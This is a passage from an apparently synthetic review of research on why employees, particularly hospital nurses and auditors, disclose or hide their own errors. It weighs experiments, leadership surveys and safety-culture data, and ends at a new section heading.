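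The payment scheme makes the image explanation more plausible. In the first experiment, only two of the 20 rounds counted towards earnings. Disclosing a mistake brought a worker a net gain of about €1.15 in a round that counted, so its expected value when she decided was about 12 cents. In the second experiment, only one round counted, which reduced the expected gain to about 6 cents. Expected punishments shrink in the same proportion, but embarrassment does not, because she would feel it in every round. A slight reluctance to look careless would have been enough to keep her quiet. The small stakes also make the hiding rates a poor guide to behaviour on a hospital ward, where both the harm from silence and the shame of disclosure can be far greater.

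The worry about looking incompetent may be well founded. Research published in the Journal of Management Studies found that when an employee shares an error, her leader can think less of her ability but more of her integrity, and that both opinions affect how much the leader trusts her. A worker in a colour-naming game probably cares more about seeming able than seeming honest, especially if nobody can find out that she was dishonest.

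### Anonymous reports, and reports that change something

Sloof and colleagues knew of one other experiment, reported in *To hide or not to hide?* (Baader, Bowen and colleagues, 2024). It tested two reasons for silence together: fear of dismissal, and futility, the expectation that a report will have no consequences. Workers decided whether to report mistakes, and managers could fire workers. A worker could not tell whether a mistake was her own fault or the result of circumstances outside her control, so a report gave the manager only uncertain evidence of her ability.

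Each participant took part in one of four versions of the experiment, which varied whether reports were anonymous and how likely the organisation was to respond. Reducing both fear, through anonymity, and futility, through likelier responses, raised reporting by about 20 percentage points and also increased the organisation's income. Baader and colleagues describe the two changes as complementary, which suggests that a hospital would gain less from an anonymous reporting system if it ignored the reports. This fits the complaints of nurses who wrote careful reports and heard nothing back.

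Anonymity protects a worker from both dismissal and embarrassment, so the result does not show how much of the silence comes from fear of each. Anonymous workers also avoid the leader's reaction, so it cannot show what would happen if the leader knew who had made the mistake and responded well. An anonymous report may be harder to act on, since nobody can ask the reporter follow-up questions or tell her what came of it.

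### What auditors say they would report

Accounting researchers have run experiments in which participants are randomly assigned different descriptions of how an office treats people who make mistakes. In 2010, Gold and colleagues gave a case to 198 German auditors from a Big Four accounting firm, most of them fairly new to the job. In the case, an auditor is tidying a client's file before the final review when an error turns up. The error brings the known overstatement of the client's profit to €998,000, just below the auditors' €1 million threshold for a material misstatement, meaning one large enough to matter to readers of the accounts. The client's president wants as few corrections as possible.

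Some participants read that the office had an open climate, where staff discuss errors and help each other correct them. Others read about a blame climate, where people are expected to get things right the first time and an error could count against someone who later wanted to transfer offices. The case also varied in who had made the error and whether it was a miscalculation or a failure to do a necessary calculation. Participants then rated how likely they would be to report the error, from 0 to 10.

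The average rating was 8.78 in the open climate and 8.33 in the blame climate. This difference came from errors that a colleague had made, which averaged 8.91 in the open climate and 7.86 in the blame climate. For the auditor's own errors, the average was slightly higher in the blame climate (8.80) than in the open one (8.65), but the difference was not significant. The experiment therefore found no benefit from an open climate for disclosing one's own mistakes.

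One reason may be that the ratings had little room to rise, since about a third of participants gave the highest possible answer. In a pilot with 176 other auditors and a somewhat different case, only 7 percent did, and the gap between climates was larger (7.01 against 5.62). But the pilot did not compare auditors' own errors with those of colleagues, so it cannot show whether the missing effect would have appeared. *Error Management in Audit Firms* (Gold, Gronewold and Salterio, 2014), which the researchers later published on the same three factors, defines an office's climate by how superiors treat staff who discover errors.

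*Reporting Self-Made Errors* (Gold, Gronewold and Salterio, 2013), another study by the same researchers, found that climate did matter for self-made errors. Two differences might explain this. Superiors were extremely unlikely to find the errors, which in theory makes their expected reaction matter more. The researchers also asked participants what they thought other members of the organisation would report. People may be franker about others than about themselves, but they may also be too cynical about others.

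The experiments gave conflicting results about which errors are most sensitive to blame. In the 2013 study and the 2010 pilot, the effect was larger for conceptual errors than for miscalculations. In the main 2010 experiment, climate made a difference of almost a full point for miscalculations and none for conceptual errors. The researchers had predicted that pattern, reasoning that a conceptual error looks like incompetence and that auditors would be wary of admitting one even in a friendly office. It seems best not to rely on either pattern.

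All of these numbers also come from answers about a hypothetical office. Gold, Detzen and colleagues, in *Walking the Talk?*, found that auditors express an open attitude to learning from errors but adopt defensive strategies because they fear the repercussions. So a rating of 8 or 9 out of 10 may partly reflect what auditors believe a good auditor ought to say. In an anonymous laboratory experiment, students hid more than a third of their mistakes when they had little to lose by disclosing them.

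### Confessing to something deliberate

Two other experiments examined how the prospect of punishment affects people's willingness to confess, but in both, people confessed to something they had chosen to do. According to brief descriptions by Sloof and colleagues, participants in Utikal's *A fault confessed is half redressed* (2012) could confess to a "mistake" from which they had gained, and those in Galeotti and Rose's *Costly Confessions* (2024) could confess to a profitable lie.

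Someone who confesses to a lie reveals a choice, whereas a worker who admits to clicking the wrong colour reveals something about her ability. Managers also have a reason to punish deliberate acts even when people confess to them, since leniency might encourage more of them, and just culture policies likewise distinguish deliberate acts from honest mistakes. Results about confessed lies may therefore be a poor guide to how people handle honest mistakes.

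Experiments on whistleblowing are even less directly relevant, because the reporter has usually done nothing wrong, but they do test formal protection from a leader's reaction. Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2018) found in a laboratory experiment that protecting whistleblowers led to more reports of misbehaviour. It also led to unfounded claims, which gave prosecutors less reason to investigate. Sloof and colleagues' experiments, like their model, did not allow for false reports.

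### The effect of one reaction on the next report

The managers in the experiments by Sloof and colleagues chose their own reactions, so it is hard to tell how any one reaction affected later disclosure. If workers hid more mistakes under harsh managers, for example, the harshness might have silenced them, or the managers might have turned harsh because so many of their projects had failed without explanation. Baader and colleagues' managers also chose whom to fire. The auditor studies avoid this problem by assigning the climate at random, but the auditors only read about it, and none had a real mistake to disclose.

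The data from the changing teams might partly show how a manager's reaction affects later reporting. Workers were randomly matched with a manager each round, so some who disclosed a mistake happened to get a harsh one. One could compare how they handled their next mistake with how workers who had disclosed to a less harsh manager handled theirs. Since everyone saw the punishments, one could make the same comparison for workers who had only watched. Sloof and colleagues do not report such an analysis. It would also only capture what workers conclude about managers in general, because they would have a different manager the next time, while the nurse who gave the wrong dose will probably report to the same one.

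A more direct test would have a computer decide at random, whenever a worker disclosed a mistake, whether the manager thanked her or docked her pay. The team would then stay together while the researchers counted how many later mistakes she and her colleague disclosed. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment, although it need not be expensive, since participants in Sloof and colleagues' first experiment earned about €17 each.

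People who never disclose a first mistake get no reaction to it, so even this test could show only how they respond to seeing a manager react to someone else. To learn whether a kind reaction can persuade them to disclose their own mistakes, researchers would have to look at the disclosures of workers who had kept quiet until they saw how the manager treated another person.

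## Surveys of inclusive leaders and their teams

Workers in the laboratory experiments spent at most ten rounds with the same manager. Staff who fill in workplace surveys may have worked for the same leader for years and expect to continue, so their situation is closer to that of the nurse who gave the wrong dose. But nobody assigned these leaders to their teams at random, and the researchers mostly measured how staff feel about speaking up, which may differ from what they do after a mistake.

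### Rank and the inclusive doctor

In neonatal intensive care units, which treat premature and very sick babies, doctors, nurses and respiratory therapists look after the same patients but differ in status. Nembhard and Edmondson wanted to know whether lower-ranking staff feel less safe speaking up, and whether the doctors in charge can change that. They invited 40 units in the United States and Canada that belonged to the same quality-improvement programme, and 23 took part. Of the staff contacted, 1,440 (46 percent) returned the survey. The main analyses cover 100 physicians, 998 nurses and 131 respiratory therapists.

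Staff used a scale from 1 to 7 to rate four statements about psychological safety, including "Members of this NICU are able to bring up problems and tough issues," and three items on leader inclusiveness. Each unit's inclusiveness score was the average of only the nurses' and therapists' answers, because doctors may see themselves as more inclusive than their colleagues see them.

Physicians felt safer than nurses, and nurses felt safer than respiratory therapists. The published correlation implies that physicians scored about half a point higher than everyone else. The gap varied by unit, and in some units the three professions felt similarly safe.

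Nembhard and Edmondson expected inclusiveness to explain this variation by moderating the link between rank and safety, that is, by changing how strong it is. Nurses under an inclusive doctor would feel nearly as safe as the doctor, while nurses under a dismissive one would feel much less safe. The results fit this prediction (p = 0.02), but they are weaker evidence than they look. Testing whether the gap shrinks steadily as inclusiveness rises takes one degree of freedom, or roughly one comparison. This test used 18, so the analysis seems to have treated almost every unit's score as a separate category. Such a test can show that the gap differed between units, but not that it was smaller where doctors were more inclusive, for which the researchers rely on a graph.

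Diabes, Ervin and colleagues, in *Psychological Safety in Intensive Care Unit Rounding Teams*, did not find the same ranking of professions. In 2017 they surveyed staff in 12 intensive care units in Pennsylvania on ten consecutive weekdays and received 553 responses from 270 people. Psychological safety did not differ significantly between nurses, respiratory therapists, trainee doctors, pharmacists and other practitioners. But the analysis left out the senior doctors who led the teams, the people most likely to have felt safe. The result casts some doubt on the smaller gap between nurses and therapists, but hardly any on the gap between senior doctors and everyone else.

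The two surveys agree more closely on inclusiveness itself, which both linked to psychological safety. Among the neonatal units, a one-point difference in inclusiveness was associated with a 0.53-point difference in psychological safety, on seven-point scales. In Pennsylvania, the associated difference was 0.32 points on five-point scales (95 percent confidence interval 0.24 to 0.41), after Diabes and colleagues adjusted for workload, how clear people were about their roles, and how often they had worked with that day's leader. *Antecedents of Workplace Psychological Safety in Public Safety and Frontline Healthcare*, a scoping review, includes five studies of this relationship in high-risk occupations.

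How often people had worked with the leader made no difference to how safe they felt. People may still learn from a leader's past reactions, because experience would teach some staff that their leader is kind and others that theirs is harsh, and these effects could cancel out on average.

### From feeling safe to doing something

Nembhard and Edmondson also proposed that inclusive doctors make staff feel psychologically safe, and that staff who feel safe put more effort into improving care. Psychological safety would then be a mediator, a step by which doctors' inclusiveness affects staff effort.

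To test this, they compared the averages of the 23 units. Units that scored one point higher on inclusiveness scored, on average, 0.41 points higher on engagement in quality improvement. That difference fell to 0.11 once they controlled for psychological safety. The drop of 0.30 is the product of the link from inclusiveness to safety (0.53) and the link from safety to engagement among units with equally inclusive doctors (0.57). Taken at face value, these figures mean that nearly three-quarters of the link between inclusiveness and engagement runs through safety.

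That fraction is very uncertain with so few units. The published statistics imply a 95 percent confidence interval of about −0.24 to 0.46 for the remaining direct link, and the upper end is larger than the entire original link. The results would also fit a different explanation, in which staff who were already keen on improvement felt safer as a result and thought better of their doctors. Engagement is also quite different from disclosure. One item asks whether the respondent would like to be very involved in the unit's improvement efforts in the coming year, and a nurse could sincerely say yes while keeping quiet about a wrong dose.

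Hirak and colleagues (2012), in *Linking Leader Inclusiveness to Work Unit Performance*, looked somewhat more closely at how mistakes are handled. They surveyed 224 members of 55 units in a large hospital about their leaders and how safe they felt. Four months later, according to a summary by the Institute of Coaching (2021), they asked members how well their unit learned from failures, for instance by openly discussing why something had gone wrong. After another two months, senior managers rated each unit's performance.

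Units where people felt safer reported more learning from failures, and units that reported more learning received better performance ratings later. The overall standardised link between safety and later performance fell from 0.47 to 0.05 when Hirak and colleagues accounted for learning. This suggests that feeling safe helps a unit mainly if its members examine what went wrong. The evidence is stronger than the engagement result because people outside the unit rated its performance. Still, the researchers measured inclusiveness and safety in the same first survey, so the later data cannot establish which came first.

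Inclusiveness had a stronger link with safety in units that were performing poorly. Hirak and colleagues think that members of these units are more disoriented and pay closer attention to cues from their leader, whereas members of successful units tend to feel safe whatever the leader does. They describe a vicious cycle in which poor performance brings repercussions that make people too afraid to discuss the failures they need to fix. An inclusive leader might break the cycle. Another possible explanation is that people in successful units already gave high safety scores, which left little room for a good leader to raise them. Either way, the result resembles the one for rank, in that inclusiveness seems to matter most to people with the most to fear.

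Diabes and colleagues found no such benefit in records of patient care. They checked how many eligible patients each day received two recommended practices: lung-protective ventilation (a gentler way of running a ventilator) and a trial of whether the patient could breathe without help. Neither was significantly more common when the team felt safer, and both were estimated to be slightly less common. A one-point rise in team safety went with a 23 percent lower rate of lung-protective ventilation, with an interval from 43 percent lower to 4 percent higher.

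Little can be read into this, because most teams gave the breathing trial to every eligible patient and so could not have done better. Half of all teams also had safety scores between 4.03 and 4.50, which leaves few teams with low scores for comparison. Respiratory therapists do much of this work, but only 40 of the 112 teams had one among the respondents. The practices may also depend more on written protocols than on anyone speaking up. Although the records showed no link with safety, staff who felt safer did rate their teams as working better together, by 0.30 points for each point of safety.

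### Leaders who admit their own mistakes

A leader who admits some of her own mistakes can show her team what happens to people who admit them. In *When Leaders Acknowledge Their Own Errors, Will Employees Follow Suit?*, Zhang, Zhao and Yin (2023) studied this in 95 teams of designers at an architectural company in East China. Typical errors included a building that turned out to block daylight and a colour that did not match the scheme. The leaders rated how many of their own errors they shared with their team, from 0 (none) to 6 (all). Six weeks later, 353 team members used the same scale to rate how many of their own errors they shared with their leader.

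This scale is unusual because it measures something like the reporting rate. Zhang and colleagues chose it for that reason, since other people might notice how often someone admits an error but cannot see the errors that person hides. Its weakness is that members had to judge their own honesty. They could not count errors they had never noticed, and someone who hides mistakes from her boss might not admit it on a questionnaire, even a confidential one.

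Members shared more of their errors when their leaders did. A one-point difference in the leader's score went with a 0.19-point difference in the members' scores. If the scale runs evenly from 0 to 100 percent, members whose leader shared every error would disclose about 19 percentage points more of their own than members whose leader shared none. That difference would be worthwhile, though few leaders are at either extreme.

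Zhang and colleagues explain the link through social learning, the idea that people copy role models whose behaviour seems to turn out well. They also found that members thought leaders who shared errors were more ethical, and that members who saw their leader as more ethical shared more errors themselves. This perception appeared to account for about 0.09 points of the leader's influence (95 percent confidence interval 0.008 to 0.19).

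A team member has reason to be wary of this example, however. Seniority protects a leader who announces a mistake, so a junior designer who sees her go unpunished learns little about what would happen to him. The results give some support to this worry. Where members said that their team discussed errors openly and learned from them, they shared 0.53 points more for each additional point they gave their leader on the ethics scale. Where the team did not do this, the increase was only 0.07 points. The difference just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.054).

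Psychological safety also predicted error sharing in the same analysis. With leaders' own error sharing held constant, members of teams that scored one point higher for safety scored 0.44 points higher for sharing. This is some of the more direct survey evidence that people who feel safe disclose a larger share of their mistakes, but it also relies on members' self-reports.

### What an admission does to someone's image

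Leaders may think less of employees who admit mistakes. *The Double-Edged Sword of Error Sharing in Organizations*, by Zhang, Zhao and Yin, examined this risk in two field studies and an experiment. The loss in perceived ability and the gain in perceived integrity did not differ significantly in size, which leaves open whether leaders typically trust an employee more or less after an admission.

Sharing more severe errors lowered perceived ability more but also raised perceived integrity more, according to *Does employees’ proactive error sharing impair or enhance leader trust*, published by the Journal of Management Studies. Perceived integrity also rose more when the errors were hard for colleagues to see, since nobody was forcing the employee to speak.

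By this account, a nurse who reports a serious wrong dose that only she knew about should impress her manager with her honesty. But she also has the most to lose by reporting it. If the mistake had been obvious, her manager would have thought less of her ability anyway, and admitting it would have done little further harm. Because the mistake was hidden, her manager thinks less of her ability only because she reported it. Seeming more honest may not make up for that if she has just asked for more responsibility and her manager cares mainly about skill.

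A manager may react harshly to mistakes because she thinks that accepting them would make her look weak or unable to get good work out of her staff. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Dimitrova and van Hooft, 2021) tested whether this fear is justified. Its 73 participants, recruited through flyers in a Dutch university canteen, guided trains in a computer simulation with written help from a fictitious online leader. One version of the leader followed the motto "To err is human" and encouraged people to learn from errors. Another followed "Better safe than sorry" and told them to concentrate on avoiding errors. A third gave them neutral facts about Dutch railways.

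Participants thought the leader who accepted errors was warmer than the neutral leader, and the leader who stressed avoiding errors was colder. They did not think the accepting leader was less competent. She averaged 3.63 for competence on a five-point scale, against 3.16 for the neutral leader. This difference is not quite significant, but the published figures imply an interval from about −0.04 to 0.98, so any loss in perceived competence would probably be very small. Since participants were assigned at random, the leader's message must have caused the difference in warmth. However, they had known her for about 15 minutes and would never depend on her for a promotion.

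Dimitrova and van Hooft also surveyed 454 employees of 95 managers in Belgium. Employees who said their manager encouraged learning from errors rated that manager as both warmer and more competent. Each additional point of encouragement went with a rating a little over a third of a point higher on a seven-point scale. The managers handed out the questionnaires themselves, to as few as three of their staff, so they could have chosen people who liked them. Even so, the two studies together give managers little reason to fear that tolerating honest mistakes will make them look incompetent.

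These surveys do not show that managers can safely admit their own mistakes. Dimitrova and van Hooft cite earlier research in which employees saw leaders who made errors in their work as less competent. The Chinese designers saw leaders who shared errors as more ethical, but Zhang and colleagues did not ask whether the designers also saw those leaders as less skilled. If leaders face the same trade-off between integrity and ability as their staff, a confident leader with a good record can probably safely admit more mistakes than a new one.

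### Why good ratings go together

Suppose ten nurses work for the same manager. Five enjoy their jobs and rate both the manager's inclusiveness and the ward's psychological safety 6 out of 7. The other five are worn out and rate both 4. A researcher who compared the individual answers would find a perfect correlation between inclusive leadership and psychological safety, even though the manager treats all ten nurses alike.

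Something like this could explain part of the results above. In the Belgian survey, about 89 percent of the variation in ratings of how managers handled errors was among people who worked for the same manager. Some of that is ordinary questionnaire noise, and some managers may well treat their favourites better. But some of the variation may come from employees who like their manager, or their job, and give higher ratings on everything. The studies differ in how much they depend on one person's answers.

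| Study | Who rated the leader | Outcome | Source of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nembhard and Edmondson | Nurses and therapists | Safety and engagement | Staff in the same survey |
| Hirak and colleagues | Unit members | Learning from failures | Unit members, four months later |
| | | Unit performance | Senior managers, six months later |
| Diabes and colleagues | Team members | Safety and teamwork | The same team members |
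| | | Two care practices | Patient records |
| Zhang and colleagues | The leaders themselves | Share of errors admitted | Team members, six weeks later |

Averaging the answers in each unit, as Nembhard and Edmondson did, makes individual moods matter less. In the example, the ward's averages would be 5 and 5, and a researcher would have to compare it with other wards to find any correlation. Averaging works well with the 50 or so respondents in their typical neonatal unit, but less well with the four or so per unit in Hirak and colleagues' study. Researchers could also ask some members of a unit about the leader and others about safety. Neither method helps if the whole ward is worn out. Researchers then need an outside source, such as patient records or, as in the Chinese study, the leader's own account.

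Diabes and colleagues acknowledge that good teamwork could produce good ratings for both inclusiveness and safety. A doctor can easily ask for opinions when the shift is going smoothly and the nurses' suggestions are sound. Measuring the leader first and the outcome later does not fully solve this problem, because good teams usually stay good over a few months. Measuring the outcome both times and looking at the change is better. *Error Disclosure Climate and Safety Climate Trajectories* (2023) takes this approach and shows that teams whose members shared thoughts about how events might have gone differently were more likely to have an improving safety climate, although safety climate is itself a perception.

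Intensive care units offer another way to separate the leader's effect from the team's, because their senior doctors rotate. If the same nurse works under one doctor on Monday and another on Thursday, researchers could compare how safe she feels under each. Her general outlook is the same on both days, and a rota drawn up in advance doesn't depend on how well the team is working. The daily surveys by Diabes and colleagues come close to this design, but half of the respondents answered only once, and the published analysis mixes comparisons within a person with comparisons between people.

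The most convincing approach is to change how leaders behave and see what follows. Nembhard and Edmondson describe an early attempt from 2004, in which the nurse and physician leaders of two intensive care units spent 23.5 hours learning skills such as opening a conversation and asking for ideas. Afterwards, staff thought better of the units' leadership and communication. With only two units, something else could have caused the improvement, and staff who knew about the training may have expected to see one. A stronger trial would train leaders in randomly chosen units first and the others later.

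Even a perfect trial of this kind would not show whether reporting had changed if its outcome were another questionnaire about safety. Recent research has not always gone beyond such measures. *When leaders admit their errors* (Ito, Cuconato and Chaiamarit, 2026) examines whether followers become willing to share their own errors when leaders do. *Courageous leadership and nurses' speaking-up' behavior*, a one-time survey, covers voicing concerns about errors and unsafe practices, including other people's. A trial could instead compare the mistakes staff report with those a reviewer finds independently in a sample of patient charts, before and after the training. Because the reviewer would use the same method both times, the comparison would show whether the reporting rate had changed.

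Researchers could also ask directly about the leader's reaction to mistakes, which the inclusiveness items leave out. *The Role of Nurse Managers in Promoting Psychological Safety and Patient Safety*, a scoping review, finds that how managers respond to mistakes and reports is central to whether nurses think speaking up is safe and worthwhile. Researchers could ask each nurse what her manager did the last time someone on the ward admitted a mistake, then ask her a few months later what she did about any mistakes of her own.

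## What hospital staff say happens after a report

Hospitals in many countries use a safety culture survey from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) to ask staff how many events they themselves have reported and what happens to people who make errors. The survey comes closer to measuring how leaders react to mistakes than questions about inclusive leaders, which mostly leave this out.

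### Four statements about mistakes

AHRQ released the current version of its hospital survey in 2019. Its 32 statements and questions cover ten topics, including "Response to Error". *Surveys on Patient Safety Culture (SOPS) Hospital Survey 2.0* (Famolaro, Hare and colleagues, 2021) reports results from 87,856 staff in 172 US hospitals.

| Statement | Positive answer | Average score |
|---|---|---|
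| "When staff make errors, this unit focuses on learning rather than blaming individuals" | Agree | 71% |
| "In this unit, staff feel like their mistakes are held against them" | Disagree | 62% |
| After a report, "it feels like the person is being written up, not the problem" | Disagree | 58% |
| "there is a lack of support for staff involved in patient safety errors" | Disagree | 65% |

Each score is the percentage of people who gave a positive answer, excluding those who said they didn't know or that the statement didn't apply. Suppose 100 people on a ward are asked whether they agree that mistakes are held against staff. Ten don't know, 54 disagree, 18 are neutral and 18 agree. The score is 54 out of 90, or 60 percent. Only half of the other 40 percent feel blamed, and the rest are neutral.

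A hospital's score for the topic is the average of its four percentages. The national score is the average of the hospitals' scores, so a hospital with 30 respondents counts as much as one with 4,000. The national score was 64 percent in 2021, when hospitals' scores ranged from 34 to 91 percent. It was 64 percent again in 2024, when 284,036 people in 445 hospitals responded, according to AONL's *AHRQ hospital safety culture report shows high teamwork scores*. Hospitals choose whether to submit their results, and AHRQ's *SOPS Hospital Database* warns that the data do not represent all US hospitals.

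A manager can't tell from a low score which reaction to change. Colleagues can hold a mistake against someone as easily as a manager can. According to the guidance for translators in AHRQ's *Hospital Survey Version 2.0*, "support" means services such as counselling, which a ward manager may be unable to provide.

Managers also see the response to errors as fairer than their staff do. *Surveys on Patient Safety Culture (SOPS) Hospital Survey 2.0* (Hare, Tapia and colleagues, 2022) reports average scores from 400 hospitals of 82 percent among supervisors and senior leaders, 62 percent among nurses and 55 percent among nursing aides. Managers may know more about what follows a report, but those who rely on their own impressions will probably underestimate how much blame their staff expect.

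### Much lower scores in Portugal and Iran

Fuseini, da Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Patient-Safety Culture among Emergency and Critical Care Nurses*, surveyed nurses who cared for mothers and children in a Portuguese university hospital. Their average score for a non-punitive response to errors was 27.3 percent. Chegini, Kakemam and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of patient safety culture and the leader coaching behaviour*, found a corresponding average score of 19.7 percent among 256 emergency nurses at 18 hospitals in Tabriz, Iran.

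Both studies used an older version of the survey, which has three statements on this topic. Two closely resemble the current statements about mistakes being held against staff and people being written up. The third is that staff worry that their mistakes are kept in their personnel file.

This difference explains only part of the gap. Even if no respondent had answered positively about personnel files, the other two statements would have averaged only 41 percent in the Portuguese survey and 30 percent in Tabriz. The two matching statements averaged 60 percent in the 2021 US data. The Portuguese result is weak evidence about Portugal as a whole, though, because it comes from 84 nurses in one hospital, fewer than half of those eligible.

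The nurses in Tabriz were much more positive about their managers' attitude to safety, with a score of 65.8 percent. The gap was smaller in the US data, with 80 percent for supervisors' support for safety and 64 percent for the response to error. Staff can evidently believe that a manager takes safety seriously and still expect a mistake to count against them.

### The reactions nurses describe

*Improving patient safety through identifying barriers to reporting medication administration errors* (Afaya, Konlan and Do, 2021) reviews 14 studies of 3,299 nurses. Its summaries of the studies mention the following obstacles to reporting, some of which overlap.

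| Obstacle | Studies, out of 14 |
|---|---|
| Punishment, blame or another bad reaction | 14 |
| Confusion about what counts as an error | 9 |
| Lack of time, or slow and lengthy forms | 6 |
| No feedback to the person who reported | 5 |
| Colleagues' reactions | 3 |
| Effects on job records or evaluations | 2 |

These counts are a poor guide to how much each obstacle matters. Five of the studies include, in almost the same words, the complaint that nursing administration looks at the individual rather than the system, which suggests that the researchers used related questionnaires. Nurses also could not tick a reason that the questionnaire left out.

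Nurses fear punishments ranging from a reprimand to demotion, financial penalties and dismissal, according to Smit and Peddle. Managers' accounts suggest some of this fear is realistic. Tenza, Attafuah and colleagues (2022), in *Hospital managers’ views on the state of patient safety culture*, held focus groups with 114 managers in Ghana. One described a process that could end in a warning or a signed bond of good behaviour. Others thought it right to blame someone who kept repeating an error. Another manager said the reaction depended on the supervisor, and that some would scold a person in front of patients and junior colleagues. If supervisors differ this much, a nurse who changes wards can't assume her new manager will react as the old one did.

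Blame from colleagues is harder for a leader to control. In one study that Smit and Peddle reviewed, 53 percent of nurses reported that coworkers blamed them when an error occurred. In another, 25 percent said colleagues blamed people who made errors and 22 percent said those people were humiliated, but 53 percent thought reporting an error could embarrass a coworker. People may therefore expect worse than usually happens, although embarrassment is milder than humiliation.

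In Afaya and colleagues' review, Malaysian nurses worried about how reporting would affect their job records, and Iranian nurses worried about their annual evaluations and salaries. A mark on a nurse's record can stay there after the manager who made it leaves. A manager who thanks a nurse for her honesty may not reassure her if the report could come up at her next evaluation.

Other nurses hear nothing back. Only 39 percent of the Portuguese nurses said they received feedback about changes following event reports. In the 2021 US data, an average of 69 percent of staff said their unit usually or always told them about such changes. If nobody tells staff what changed, they could think reports are useless even when the hospital acts on every one.

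### When the reporter has to write the remedy

Follow-up meant to help a hospital learn from incidents can also discourage staff from reporting them. Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 nurses at a mental health centre in Shanghai for *Perceptions and Enhancement Needs of Psychiatric Nurses on Patient Safety Competency*. One said her colleagues tried not to report less serious incidents because a report meant carrying out corrective actions and writing up "all sorts of corrective measures". She said the analysis usually blamed the nurses. Another nurse also mentioned the corrective work, and said people who reported got no recognition and were even mocked.

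The corrective plans were presumably meant to prevent further incidents. But if the people who report have to do the work, they spend their own time helping the hospital learn, while colleagues who keep quiet avoid the chore. This can happen even when a manager never shouts at staff.

The nurse in the earlier theoretical example expected a loss of 7.5 from disclosing a mistake and 10 from hiding it, so she disclosed. If disclosing also meant an afternoon of paperwork, which she counted as a loss of 3, her expected loss would rise to 10.5 and she would keep quiet. For a trivial incident that nobody else would discover, she might have no fear of disclosing but gain only 2 from the repair, so the paperwork alone would be enough to stop her.

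This fits the Shanghai nurse's remark that people left out the less serious incidents. It also fits Famolaro and colleagues' finding that 83 percent of US staff thought their unit usually or always reported mistakes that reached a patient and could have caused harm, but only 65 percent thought so of mistakes that someone caught in time. Extra work is one possible reason, and another is that some nurses don't regard near misses as errors.

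The same nurse said that her department resolved many incidents internally. If that means staff told their head nurse but didn't file a report in the hospital's system, they still disclosed the mistake to someone with authority. Paperwork might then reduce formal reports without making staff less open with their immediate leader. But the hospital would lose the chance to notice that several wards had the same problem.

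The evidence that extra work deters reporting is thin. Only five of the nurses discussed how the hospital handled incidents, and their interviewer was a colleague. The interviews show that this deterrence can happen but not how often it does.

### Coaching and the intention to report

Chegini and colleagues also asked the Tabriz nurses about their leaders' coaching, using 13 questions about direction, development, performance evaluation and relationships. They measured intention to report by asking whether the nurses would report a harmless error of their own or a colleague's, and whether they shared information about errors. By this measure, 43 percent had a high intention to report.

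Nurses who rated their leader's coaching one point higher scored 0.2 points higher on a five-point scale of intention to report errors (95 percent confidence interval 0.1 to 0.3), after adjustment for safety culture and personal characteristics. The difference is in points, so it is not the 20 percent increase that Chegini and colleagues describe. Few leaders differ by a whole point in coaching. A nurse who rated their leader's coaching one standard deviation above average would be expected to score only about 0.12 points higher on intention.

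The true link could be somewhat larger. The safety culture score already covers how managers treat safety and errors, so adjusting for it may remove part of good leaders' effect. But the same nurses rated both their leaders and their own intentions, which may inflate the link.

The published results also contradict each other on how well all the factors together predict intention. The reported share of variation explained is 4.7 percent, but the accompanying test statistic would require more than 40 percent. The study seems best treated as weak evidence of a small link between coaching and what nurses say they would do.

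### Why willing nurses don't report

A nurse can sincerely intend to report her errors and still not do it, because reporting takes time and she has to know how. In an Ethiopian study that Smit and Peddle reviewed, 43 percent of nurses did not know where to find an incident form or how to submit it. In an Italian one, only 40 percent knew about the online reporting system.

Colleagues can also talk a nurse out of reporting a mistake. Smit and Peddle found that some senior nurses told staff they didn't need to report an error. A nurse who gets this advice sees how someone reacts to her mistake before she files a report, and she may conclude that reports are for more serious errors.

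Researchers can easily misjudge the size of the gap because they often don't know how many nurses had anything to report. Among the Portuguese nurses, 83.3 percent had reported no events in the past year. They might have hidden mistakes, had colleagues who filed the reports, or seen few incidents. A better study would ask nurses what they intended to do about mistakes, and later ask the same nurses what they did about each one they noticed.

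### Whether fairer treatment goes with more reports

If fear keeps people quiet, reporting should be higher where staff see the response to errors as fair. Hare and colleagues' data allow a rough check of this, because they include both staff views and the percentage of people who say they reported at least one event in the past year.

| Group | Response to Error score | Reported an event in the past year |
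|---|---|---|
| Hospitals with 6–24 beds | 68% | 42% |
| Hospitals with 500 or more beds | 60% | 48% |
| Supervisors and senior leaders | 82% | 64% |
| Pharmacy staff | 70% | 58% |
| Nurses | 62% | 61% |
| Nursing aides | 55% | 36% |

The two measures are not consistently related. The smallest hospitals have the better score but the lower share of people reporting, while supervisors have both a better score and a higher share than aides. Across nine US regions, the measures' correlation is about −0.2, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few regions.

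None of these comparisons is a good test. Large hospitals may treat sicker patients and so have more events to report. Supervisors may file reports as part of their job, including reports of other people's mistakes.

Some studies do link a better climate with more reports. Fuseini and colleagues cite research in which support from hospital managers was associated with more reported events, and Smit and Peddle cite evidence that a just culture increases the number of reports. These results are more encouraging, but they too are based on counts of reports.

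### Fear, futility or effort

Fear is the best-supported explanation for why nurses don't disclose their own mistakes. It appears in every study in Afaya and colleagues' review, and nurses describe specific consequences they could face. But the evidence comes mostly from asking people why they or their colleagues don't report, and a nurse may find it easier to blame a harsh hospital than to admit that she forgot or didn't make the effort.

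The effort of reporting probably matters more for near misses and small errors, where staff have less to fear and less to gain. The belief that reporting is futile may matter most to people who have already tried it, since they may have seen that nothing happened. These obstacles add up, so staff may not report an error even if no single obstacle would have stopped them. In the theoretical example, either a kinder manager or a shorter form could have persuaded the nurse to report.

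Each barrier to reporting needs a different remedy. If staff are afraid, a leader has to change how she reacts and keep honest mistakes out of evaluations. If they think reporting is pointless, she should tell each reporter what came of the report, even if nothing will change. If reporting takes too much effort, she can take a brief account from the nurse and give the corrective plan to someone with time set aside for it. These remedies won't help much where staff don't know what counts as an error, a problem that came up in nine of the 14 studies. Those staff need clearer definitions and training.

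A leader could get some idea of which problem she has from where reports stop. If nurses tell her about mistakes but don't file them, the form or the work that follows it is a likely obstacle, although they may also worry about who else will read the report. If she hears about their mistakes only from patients or other wards, a shorter form is unlikely to help.

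## Reporting before and after public blame or legal protection

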